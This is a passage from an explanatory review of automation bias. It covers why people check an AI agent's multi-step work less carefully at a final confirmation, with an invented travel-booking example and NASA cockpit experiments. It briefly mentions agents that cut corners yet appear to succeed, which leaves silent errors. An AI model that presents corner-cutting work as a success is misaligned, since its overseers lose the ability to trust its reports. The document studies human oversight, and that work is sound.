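# Automation bias in guided tasks: why people check less when a system has done the earlier steps

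## What is automation bias, and what is different when a system has led the earlier steps?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, instead of looking and judging for oneself. For example, someone might accept a spreadsheet's total even though the receipts on the desk plainly add up to a different amount. Psychologists named the tendency in the 1990s, in research on cockpit automation, and others have since looked for it in medicine, process control and military command.

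In the classic case of automation bias, a program offers a diagnosis or a warning, and a person makes a single decision about whether to accept it. A different arrangement has become common with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools towards a goal the user has set. An agent may search, compare and fill in forms for some time before it asks the user to approve the outcome. People who have followed a system through most of a task may check its last step less carefully than they would have checked its first.

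### Bias, complacency, over-reliance and trust

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes bias and over-reliance nearly the same thing. In practice they differ. Automation bias is a tendency to trust a system too much, whether or not the system is right. Over-reliance is an event in which a person accepts a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. A bookkeeper can trust an accounting program too much for years without over-relying on it in this sense, because the program happened to be right every time. It is also not over-reliance if the bookkeeper accepts a wrong figure that no reasonable check could have exposed.

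Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. They call this somewhat circular, because if people count as complacent only after something goes wrong, the accident is both the evidence for complacency and the thing complacency is meant to explain. They point to an alternative, which is to compare how often a person checks with how often an ideal monitor would. By that measure, a pilot who ignores a fault-prone instrument is complacent even on a flight where it works, while someone who seldom checks a system that almost never errs may be checking it as much as they should.

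Roughly, complacency concerns how often a person checks the system, while automation bias concerns how much weight the person gives its output when deciding. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* presents them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines it as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They draw on social psychology to explain how beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long or takes more effort than it saves. Conversely,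 Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. A traveller who thinks poorly of a booking agent may still confirm its booking without reading it because a taxi is waiting. A survey of how much people trust an agent therefore does not measure how well they check it.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. For the corresponding behaviours, Lee and See borrow two terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting what it can do. Disuse is also a problem, because someone who reworks every step of a sound system's output gains little by using it.

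### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, someone might miss a dental appointment because their phone did not remind them, even though the appointment card was pinned above their desk. A commission error is following a system's wrong instruction or suggestion, such as when a driver follows a navigation app the wrong way into a one-way street.

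Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on a research programme with Kathleen Mosier, describes two routes to a commission error. The person may never check the other information, or may have information that contradicts the machine and follow the machine anyway. The driver may have missed the no-entry sign, or may have seen it and trusted the app instead. The car ends up facing the traffic in both cases, but a bigger sign would help only the driver who missed it.

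### Where the terms came from

The argument behind this research predates its terminology. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She argued that once engineers have automated everything they can, people are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

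Taking over a process requires skills that fade without practice and knowledge of what the process is doing right now, which Bainbridge discusses as "working storage". An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions about it, and this picture takes time to build. Manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only stood by lacks this picture and has to act on minimal information in an emergency. This condition is usually called being "out of the loop", which means no longer knowing the current state of a task because someone or something else has been doing it.

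Engineers install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge, at some higher level, whether they seem acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator could base that judgement on. Bainbridge concludes that designers have given the operator an impossible task. She also doubts that people can be forced to pay attention. A classic method was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as they can click through a confirmation box without reading it.

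Some of this does not apply to office software. A plant operator may have only seconds to react, whereas a person looking at a purchase button can usually open another window and look things up. The point about working storage applies better, because time to check is of limited use to someone who does not know what to check.

Researchers began testing these ideas in aviation experiments in the 1990s. The industry had responded to accidents blamed on human error by having computers do more of the work, including planning fuel-efficient paths, navigating and detecting faults. Skitka accepts that these aids are generally accurate and make flying safer, but she is concerned that they also create new kinds of error. She and Mosier called the source of those errors "automation bias".

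### What a guided task adds

When a program marks a spot on a scan, it gives the radiologist a single piece of advice. The radiologist can examine the scan, has their own question to answer (whether the spot is a tumour), and can form a view to compare with the program's. A guided task has several steps, and an automated system has carried out or directed the earlier ones. By the time the person has to decide anything, they lack most of the radiologist's advantages.

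One difference is that the user has already seen a run of steps that all looked fine. Some of those steps may contain silent errors, which are mistakes that produce no warning, failed test or other visible sign. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent can appear to succeed after losing track of key information or cutting corners. They argue that such failures become harder to notice as the system becomes more seamless.

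The user has also not done the work, and so has none of what Bainbridge calls working storage. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and describe what a person would have to do to approve an action properly. The approver would have to assess each decision as an expert in the task, foresee unintended results, follow the agent's plan across its steps, and keep track of its goal, current state and past actions. Older predictive systems produced one output to judge, such as a risk score. An agent produces a stream of reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan faster than anyone can meaningfully review it.

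The system's earlier choices also shape the result itself. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion. Someone who gives an agent a goal delegates both the work and the judgement about how to do it. Things can go wrong when the agent turns the goal into a plan and again when it turns the plan into actions, which Passi and Singh call the "goal-plan-execution gap". The finished product may not show the assumptions and substitutions the agent made in those steps. This is perhaps the sharpest contrast with the radiologist, who knows what the question is, whereas in a guided task the system's earlier choices have already settled what the last question is about.

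A final confirmation is a single request, at the end of a guided task, that the user approve the result or the last action. The user must then check everything that nobody checked earlier, when saying no means throwing away something that looks finished. Psychologists have several explanations for why people might check less at this point, including learned trust and the desire to save effort.

### A work trip in eight steps

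An invented case makes this concrete. An employee asks an agent to arrange travel to a three-day meeting in Edinburgh. The organisers first proposed Tuesday 9 to Thursday 11 February, then moved the meeting to the same days in March. Both messages are in the employee's inbox. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the correspondence and notes the city and the venue.
2. It sets the travel dates, and takes them from the older message: February instead of March.
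3. It checks the employee's calendar for those dates and finds them free.
4. It searches for trains.
5. It picks a return journey at sensible times, within the employer's spending limit.
6. It picks a hotel near the venue.
7. It fills in the traveller's name and the payment details.
8. It puts everything into one basket and displays a button: "Confirm purchase, £400".

Only step two is wrong. Each later step follows reasonably from the date supplied in step two, and the calendar check seems to confirm that date, although it is for the wrong month. Outside leap years, dates in February fall on the same weekdays as those in March, so "Tuesday 9 to Thursday 11" matches whatever the employee half remembers.

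| On the last screen | Not on the last screen |
|---|---|
| The total, £400, and the button | The price of the same trip in March |
| "Tue 9 – Thu 11 Feb", in the booking summary | The date of the meeting, and the message from which the agent took its dates |
| The train times and the name of the hotel | The options the agent passed over, and why |
| The traveller's name and the last digits of the card | The refund terms |

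The wrong month is in plain view, but nothing marks it as wrong. To catch it, the employee must either remember the correct month or open the organisers' latest message, which might take half a minute. Pressing the button counts as over-reliance because such a quick check would have exposed the mistake. It is a commission error, since the employee follows a wrong suggestion. One could equally call it an omission error, since no warning about the date appeared and the employee did not look for a problem.

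Commercial products already come close to this. In Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, the writer chose a Southwest flight and told the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to book it. The assistant selected the fare class, entered the personal details and, as the writer had asked, paused for confirmation before paying with a stored card. Google leaves more to the customer. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) describes hotel bookings in which the user picks the room type and reviews details such as the cancellation policy before paying. The agent in the Edinburgh case went further than either because it also chose the dates.

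### Four ways an agent can ask

An agent can show a permission prompt before every action, such as opening a message or running a search. It can ask for plan approval, so that the user accepts or changes the steps before any begin. It can stop at chosen points, such as after setting the dates and again before paying. Or it can ask only for a final confirmation, as in the trip to Edinburgh.

Researchers tend to classify AI agents by the user's remaining role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a five-level scheme of this kind and traces graded automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also sets out five levels, in which the user is an operator who directs every action, a collaborator who shares the planning and the work, a consultant whom the agent asks for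 expertise and preferences, an approver who gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, or an observer who can do little more than monitor. The employee facing the £400 button is an approver, and the paper leaves open how to prevent disengagement and "meaningless approvals" in that role.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), as chains of action become longer and more complex, people cannot approve every action, so human decisions belong at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. OpenAI promised something similar when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode, saying the system would request permission before "actions of consequence" (quoted by Passi and Singh). Choosing those points is harder than it sounds. Setting a date spends no money and alters no file, so an agent that stops only for consequential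 actions would complete step two without asking and first stop at the payment.

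## Why might people check less at the end of a guided task?

The employee may press the £400 button without opening the organisers' latest message for any of several reasons. They may have come to expect the agent to be right, or been busy with other work while it ran. They may not know enough about the state of the booking to see what needs checking. They may be considering only the dates on the screen, or feel that checking was partly the agent's job. Each reason calls for a different remedy. A warning that agents make mistakes could help someone who trusts the agent too much, but would do little for someone who has forgotten that the meeting moved.

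### Each correct step raises expectations

The simplest explanation is that people learn from experience. Each time a user sees the agent complete a step with no apparent mistake, they expect a little more strongly that the next step will be right. As mistakes seem less likely, checking seems less useful, and at some point the user stops checking. This fits Lee and See's account of how beliefs about a system lead to reliance on it.

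A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how quickly expectations can rise. Suppose the user starts with no idea how accurate the agent is and treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* correct steps in a row, the probability that the next step is correct is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The apparent risk of a mistake therefore falls from 1/2 before the first step to 1/9 after the seventh. Users don't do this calculation, but if their trust grows in roughly this way, they will check each step less closely than the one before.

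The formula would make the employee too confident about the Edinburgh trip. It requires the number of correct steps, but the employee can only count the steps that looked correct, so the wrong date at step two counts as a success. The steps are also not independent trials. The searches after step two all used the February date, so their success is almost no evidence that the date is right. Pressing the button also approves all the steps together, and the chance that they are all right is lower than the chance that any one of them is. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete eight steps without a mistake only about two times in three.

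If people check less mainly because they have learned to expect the system to be right, they should check more after seeing it make a mistake. An employee who sees the agent misspell their name at step seven should check step eight more carefully. Experimenters have tested this explanation by varying how reliable a system is and how long it runs without an error.

In one of Skitka's experiments for NASA, students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. Yet the students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently stop looking without overestimating the system, although believing that it is right four times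 in five may still make them look less.

### Attention goes elsewhere

People often hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. For example, an employee might answer email while the agent compares trains, and only glance at the agent's progress. When the confirmation appears, the employee sees a total within the spending limit, presses the button and goes back to the inbox.

Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the tasks a person still does by hand. They cite eye-tracking research in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. Other researchers put that display in the centre of the screen, and people still became complacent. Merritt and colleagues also report an experiment in which a system's reliability affected complacency when people had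 several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Learned expectation alone can't easily explain this result, since people with one task can also learn that the system is reliable.

People find it difficult to spot rare errors even when they have nothing else to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within about half an hour. Bainbridge drew on this research when she argued that people cannot effectively monitor a machine when very little happens. Similarly, someone who has read forty harmless lines of an agent's log may well skim the forty-first.

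Mitchell and colleagues point out that people do not easily switch mid-task from quick, routine thinking to the slow, deliberate thinking that a real check requires. Someone who has clicked through an agent's earlier requests may therefore click through the last one too, even though a final confirmation ought to be easier than watching Mackworth's clock, since it comes at a definite moment and requires only brief attention.

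If divided attention is the cause, closing the inbox should improve the employee's check even if the agent has never made a visible mistake. A visible mistake should also help, by drawing attention back to the booking. Skitka's experiment only partly supports this explanation. The aided students paid less attention to the unannounced events, but there is no sign that they gave that attention to their most demanding task, which was to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They did not do that task significantly better than the other students, and they rated the work as equally difficult and reported putting in as much effort.

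### The user does not know where the task stands

Someone can also look hard for an error and still miss it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, links accidents of this sort to a loss of situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on well enough to act. Endsley's model has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

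In the Edinburgh case, perception is easy because "Tue 9 – Thu 11 Feb" is on the screen. Understanding means recognising that February was the organisers' first proposal, which they have since replaced. Prediction means realising that the traveller will arrive in Edinburgh a month early. The employee can read the date correctly and still fail at the second level, understanding.

Like the working storage of Bainbridge's plant operators, this understanding comes from doing the work. Someone who books the trip by hand finds two messages with different months and has to decide which one is current. They are likely to remember that decision when they reach the payment page. Someone who leaves the work to an agent sees a date without having to make the decision, so at the end they have nothing in mind to compare it with. Slides published by the National Academies describe both kinds of loss. With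 more automation, people look less at the process being automated and fail to understand what the automation is doing when it goes wrong. They then intervene incorrectly, too late or not at all.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information, so that those who received the program's answers took in less than those who had to work out answers themselves.

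Endsley later generalised the finding as an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley counts "longer task sequences" as a form of increased automation, so this is the explanation most directly relevant to guided tasks.

People could compensate if they knew when they had lost track. Endsley notes that those who believe their awareness is poor tend to act cautiously and gather more information. But an analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and objective measures of their awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley suggests that both could be true at different times, since a driver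 using Autopilot is freer to look around but may also stop paying attention. The employee may feel well informed after watching the earlier steps of a booking, without having learned where the dates came from.

If being out of the loop is the main cause, motivation should help little. An employee offered £50 for every mistake they find might check the spelling of their name, the digits of the card and the distance from the hotel to the venue, all of which are correct. A very determined employee would eventually reopen the correspondence too and could find the error, but they would have to check everything because they do not know what is doubtful. Showing them the organisers' latest message should work much better than a reward, and so should giving them some of the earlier steps to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores the second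 approach by studying intermediate arrangements in which the person and the computer share control.

The evidence comes mainly from people who had to take over a running process, which is a different job from approving a finished result. For AI agents, the evidence so far consists mostly of observations. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

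### Earlier choices narrow the later ones

By the time the £400 button appears, the agent has compared many trains, all of them in February. The employee may sensibly wonder whether an earlier departure would be better or whether the hotel is too expensive, while still assuming that the month is right. The March trains never appeared, so the employee isn't prompted to choose between the months.

A related effect is anchoring, in which a starting value pulls later judgements towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen 65 gave much higher estimates, even though the number had nothing to do with the question. An agent's suggestion is a more persuasive anchor because it is usually relevant to the question. Endsley describes people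 anchoring on a system's recommendation and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it, which creates confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

People can also become committed to a course of action they have started. Barry Staw showed in 1976 that business students invested more money in a failing division of a company if they had chosen that division themselves than if someone else had. The employee did not choose February, so on Staw's evidence they should find it fairly easy to abandon. But they may become more attached to the date if the agent asks them to approve it at step two, because it is then partly their own decision.

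The most direct evidence comes from a trial with an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommend a policy. The analysis included four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option.

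On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much weaker effect, shifting the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, and the trial was too small to rule out chance. But the four coin flips that set the agent's earlier preferences were enough to predict 82% of the analysts' recommendations to roll out or discontinue the policy. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

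One would expect this if earlier steps determine the outcome of the last one. An analyst can reason carefully from the results to a recommendation and still reach the one the coin flips favored, because the earlier choices affected the results. Similarly, the employee can choose sensibly among the trains on offer and still travel in the wrong month if an earlier step set the wrong month.

The comparison has limits. The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, which was not one of the researchers' planned main tests. Both options were always defensible, so the analysts had no error to catch. The agent also argued for its choices, and some analysts may simply have found the arguments convincing. The trial shows that an agent's early choices can determine the outcome of a guided task, but it does not measure how often people would overlook a wrong early choice.

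If a fixed frame is the cause, the employee is likely to check carefully but in the wrong place, and the agent's past record is likely to make little difference. It should help the employee to see an option the agent passed over, such as the price of the same trip in March, or to write down the meeting dates before seeing the agent's.

### Responsibility feels shared

People tend to put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. In experiments in the 1970s, Bibb Latané and colleagues asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could, and each person made less noise in a group than alone. Mosier and Skitka suggested that something similar happens when people share a task with an automated system. They begin to treat the system as a member of the team, assume that it is handling part of the job, and feel less obliged to do that part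 themselves. In her experiment with the flight task, Skitka asked students in a questionnaire whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility".

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin tested the idea with a task that resembles the end of a guided one. People searched images for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. The researchers told people in the team that the robot had already checked each piece, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. The Psychologist reports that people working alone found about four in five defects, while people working with the robot found about three in five. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of the images they examined, so people in the team apparently took in less of what they saw.

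That finding matters for measuring how well people check an agent's work. An employee might keep the confirmation open for a minute and scroll to the bottom without thinking about the date.

It is less clear that shared responsibility explains the result. If a competent robot has already checked the images, fewer defects should remain, and someone who expects to find few may look less carefully even while feeling fully responsible. Robohub combines the two ideas in its explanation of social loafing, which it says is common when people know that nobody will notice their contribution or when they are used to a teammate's high performance.

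To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change how responsible people feel without changing how many errors they expect. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) suggests a way. In its two experiments, people cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner, and the study examined whether feedback on each person's own performance could reduce loafing. If shared responsibility is why the employee does not check, telling them that the company will record under their name every wrong booking they approve should make them more careful, even though the agent's accuracy has not changed.

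The trial with Claude Code fits this explanation rather poorly. More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They did not seem to think the agent had shared the decision. However, the researchers asked about this afterwards, and people might claim a result as their own even if they had felt less responsible for checking it at the time.

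### How attention links complacency and bias

Several of these causes can work together. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model of how this happens and traced complacency and automation bias to the same change in attention.

The process begins with a person's readiness to rely on the system, which depends on their attitudes and on how reliable the system has been. When other tasks compete for attention, that readiness affects what the person looks at and how thoroughly they process it. Someone monitoring a system checks the instruments less often. Someone deciding whether to accept its advice collects less of the evidence that might contradict it, or looks at that evidence without taking it in. Either way, the person loses situation awareness and may make an omission or commission error if the system then fails.

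When a person pays less attention and the system does not fail, as is usually the case, they become readier to rely on it and pay even less attention the next time. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people drift into risky habits because those habits usually have no bad consequences. Their model also includes the opposite effect: when the system fails and the person notices the consequences, they trust it less and pay more attention again.

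The second loop only works if the person finds out about the failure. In a guided task with silent errors they may not, and an unnoticed mistake affects their habits in the same way as a success. After the employee approves the February booking, a confirmation email arrives and everything seems fine. They may approve several more bookings with even less attention before anyone asks why they are travelling in the wrong month. If a colleague corrects the booking without telling them, they may never learn to check more carefully.

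The model connects learned expectation, divided attention and the loss of situation awareness. It does not explain what happens when the system has removed an option before the person starts paying attention. For example, an employee who studies every line of the last screen will not see a train in March if the system has already removed that option.

### Telling the causes apart

In everyday use, the five causes usually occur together, and they all lead to the same action, pressing a button. The remedy that should restore careful checking depends on the cause.

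| Proposed cause | What should improve the check | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectation | A visible mistake by the agent, even if the user stays busy | Simulated flight and monitoring tasks |
| Divided attention | Removing the user's other work, or a visible mistake that draws attention back | Simulators and eye-tracking |
| Being out of the loop | Information about the state of the task, or a share in the earlier steps; motivation alone should help little | A navigation task in which people took over after a failure |
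| A fixed frame | Seeing the options the agent dropped, or forming an answer before seeing the agent's | The trial with Claude Code, a guided task but with no errors to catch |
| Shared responsibility | Making the user individually answerable, with nothing else changed | The Berlin inspection task, in which a robot had done one earlier step |

Being out of the loop and having a fixed frame are particularly hard to tell apart, because in both cases a conscientious person reads the whole screen and misses the error. One way to separate them would be to give the booking and the inbox to a colleague who has not followed the task. The colleague knows even less than the employee about what the agent did, but has not spent ten minutes looking at trains in February. The colleague should do no better than the employee if the problem is missing knowledge, but should be more likely to start by asking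 when the meeting is if the problem is the frame.

Unlike the employee, the colleague would not have seen a run of successful steps, and might also feel solely responsible for the check. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter would have to tell the colleague that the first seven steps had seemed to go well and that the employee would be checking the booking too.

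## What did experiments in cockpits and control rooms find?

The early experiment closest to a guided task is a NASA simulation of electronic checklists. The crew flew several legs with a computer that marked off much of each procedure for them, and then had to make a hard decision.

### A checklist that filled itself in

Airline pilots work through checklists to confirm that they have set controls such as the flaps and fuel pumps. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two touch-screen versions. In the "manual-sensed" version, a pilot touched each item and the computer then checked whether the crew had done it. In the "automatic-sensed" version, the computer scanned the whole list as soon as it opened and turned the completed items green. It could sense about 70% of the items. The pilots dealt only with the rest and any items the computer found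 undone.

Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline took part, four using each checklist. Segal (1994) later analysed the videotapes and described the flights in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*. The crews trained for a day and then flew a series of short legs, with real air traffic controllers on the radio. Just after takeoff on the last leg, an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. Another aircraft reported hitting birds. Nothing else indicated a fire, but both engines had lost power, and the right one was vibrating and producing very little thrust.

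In Mosier's account, the engine instruments showed the left engine recovering and the right one getting worse, but the electronic aids gave the crew instructions to shut down the "fire damaged" left engine. A crew that obeyed would have to fly home on the weaker engine.

One of the four crews with a paper checklist shut down the wrong engine. So did two of the four with the manual-sensed checklist and three of the four with the automatic-sensed one, although one of those three restarted the engine at once. Crews with more automatic checklists also discussed fewer pieces of information about the problem. Segal counted everything the crews said to each other and found that they did not talk less overall.

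Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded that a checklist can discourage pilots from gathering information if it encourages them to read the state of the aircraft from the list instead of from the aircraft. They drew the same conclusion about crews who carried out the steps from memory. This suggests that the computer is not the only cause, since pilots who know a procedure by heart can apparently also run through it without checking the aircraft.

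The groups were very small. If the type of checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews in the paper-checklist and automatic-sensed groups were going to shut down an engine anyway, dividing the eight at random into two groups of four would produce a split of three to one or wider about half the time. Segal notes that the original analysis included no rigorous statistical test.

The automatic-sensed crews did better on other measures from the same flights. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout rated them highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5, against about 3.9 for the paper crews. They also finished the routine checklist after engine start significantly faster. Segal adds that good performance could instead be judged by how soon a crew landed, since many training programmes tell pilots to land first and solve the problem on the ground.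 Five of the six crews who landed soonest had an electronic checklist.

The simulation is therefore better evidence of how a guided task might go wrong than of how often it does. It also differs from the Edinburgh booking in that the computer had made no mistake in the earlier steps, and the items it turned green were complete. The crew responded wrongly to an ambiguous warning after the computer had relieved them of much of their usual checking.

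### Students who followed an aid they knew to be fallible

The simulated flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999 is much larger. Students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. The experiment also tested what students did when the aid gave them wrong information.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. While keeping their symbol on a moving target, they had to press a button whenever they passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six, for example by reporting a gauge in the red when it was not.

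The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. When asked afterwards, every student with the aid remembered that the gauges and map were accurate. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. A correct answer was on the same screen each time, and reading it took no expertise.

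Even so, the aid improved the students' overall scores. The breakdown below comes from averages Skitka reports, except for the last figure in the third row, which follows from the unaided group's total.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
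| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If the students had behaved the same way throughout, the overall gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. This calculation also treats every error as equally serious, which is harmless in a laboratory but wouldn't be in a cockpit, where following a false fire alarm could be worse than missing a dozen map markers.

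In a questionnaire after the flights, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). This fits the idea that people check less because they feel they share responsibility with the aid. But students who had relied on the aid for an hour might well have agreed for that reason alone.

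The aid failed about once every five or six minutes, far more often than anyone would tolerate in an aircraft. It is hard to say whether the experiment understates or overstates the problem. People who meet a fault every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than people who meet one a year, so it may understate it. Later experimenters varied the aid's reliability to test this. But the students lost only a point for following a wrong instruction in the simulator, which may have made them less careful than people with more at stake. They also had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it reset, far less time than someone has before pressing a purchase button.

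### A second person did not help

Cockpits usually have two pilots, so Skitka tested whether the second catches what the first misses. Another 144 students took part, 96 in pairs and 48 alone. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Skitka also refers to a parallel simulation with professional pilots in which two-person crews still made these errors, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

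This experiment at least partly replicated the first, using the same software and a new group of students. The rates were somewhat lower the second time, but the difference is hard to interpret. Students met failures more often, with the same number spread over four flights instead of eight, and some had received training about the errors.

The result applies to approvals at work. A company might require a manager to approve the Edinburgh booking after the employee does. If the manager is busy and sees the same summary with the same February dates, the second approval may add very little. The co-pilots were also solving multiplication problems, though, and a second checker with nothing else to do might perform better.

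### Choosing a target with an aid that is wrong one time in five

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues used a task closer to a military control room. Their 100 participants looked at a map of friendly and enemy units and had ten seconds to choose which enemy to engage and which artillery unit to use. An aid recommended a pairing. Participants could click a button to see the distances the recommendation was based on, so checking it took one click and a few seconds' thought.

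Participants chose correctly about 83% of the time when working alone and about 89% of the time with an aid that was right on 80% of trials. As in Skitka's experiment, they did better overall with the aid, but worse when it was wrong than when it was right.

By the calculation above, Skitka's students would roughly break even with an aid that is wrong one time in five, yet these participants still did better with such an aid than without it. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone did the unaided trials first, then 50 trials with a perfect aid, and only then the trials with the unreliable one. The researchers had also selected participants for particular variants of a gene, and the group with one set of variants resisted the wrong advice much better than the other group. The average drop may therefore not apply to people in general, and one experiment is not enough to establish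 the genetic explanation.

### Airline pilots remembered evidence that was not there

Professionals might do better than students, who have little training and less at stake. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

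Pilots made these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how pilots in the simulator shut down an engine in response to a false alert, although they said afterwards that such an alert alone would not justify a shutdown. Because they knew the rule, a written test or an interview about how they use automation would not have predicted their error.

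Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. For example, a real engine fire usually comes with other signs, such as abnormal instrument readings. A pilot who has acted on a fire alert may later recall seeing those signs even if they never appeared.

The alert may have changed what the pilots thought they saw at the time, so that they acted on evidence that seemed real to them. Or they may have acted on the alert alone and filled in the rest when asked to explain their actions. Pilots would give the same account in an interview after the flight either way, so the interview can't show which happened. The difference matters for prevention because pilots in the first case may still misread the instruments when they look at them, while those in the second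 never looked.

Either way, people's reports of their own checking are poor evidence that they checked. An employee who approved the February booking might sincerely recall comparing the dates with the organisers' message without having opened it. An employer would need a record of whether the employee opened the message. The same caution applies to any study that asks users of AI agents how carefully they review what the agent does.

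The experimenters also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and these pilots may have differed from the others in many other ways.

### Taking over once the automation has gone

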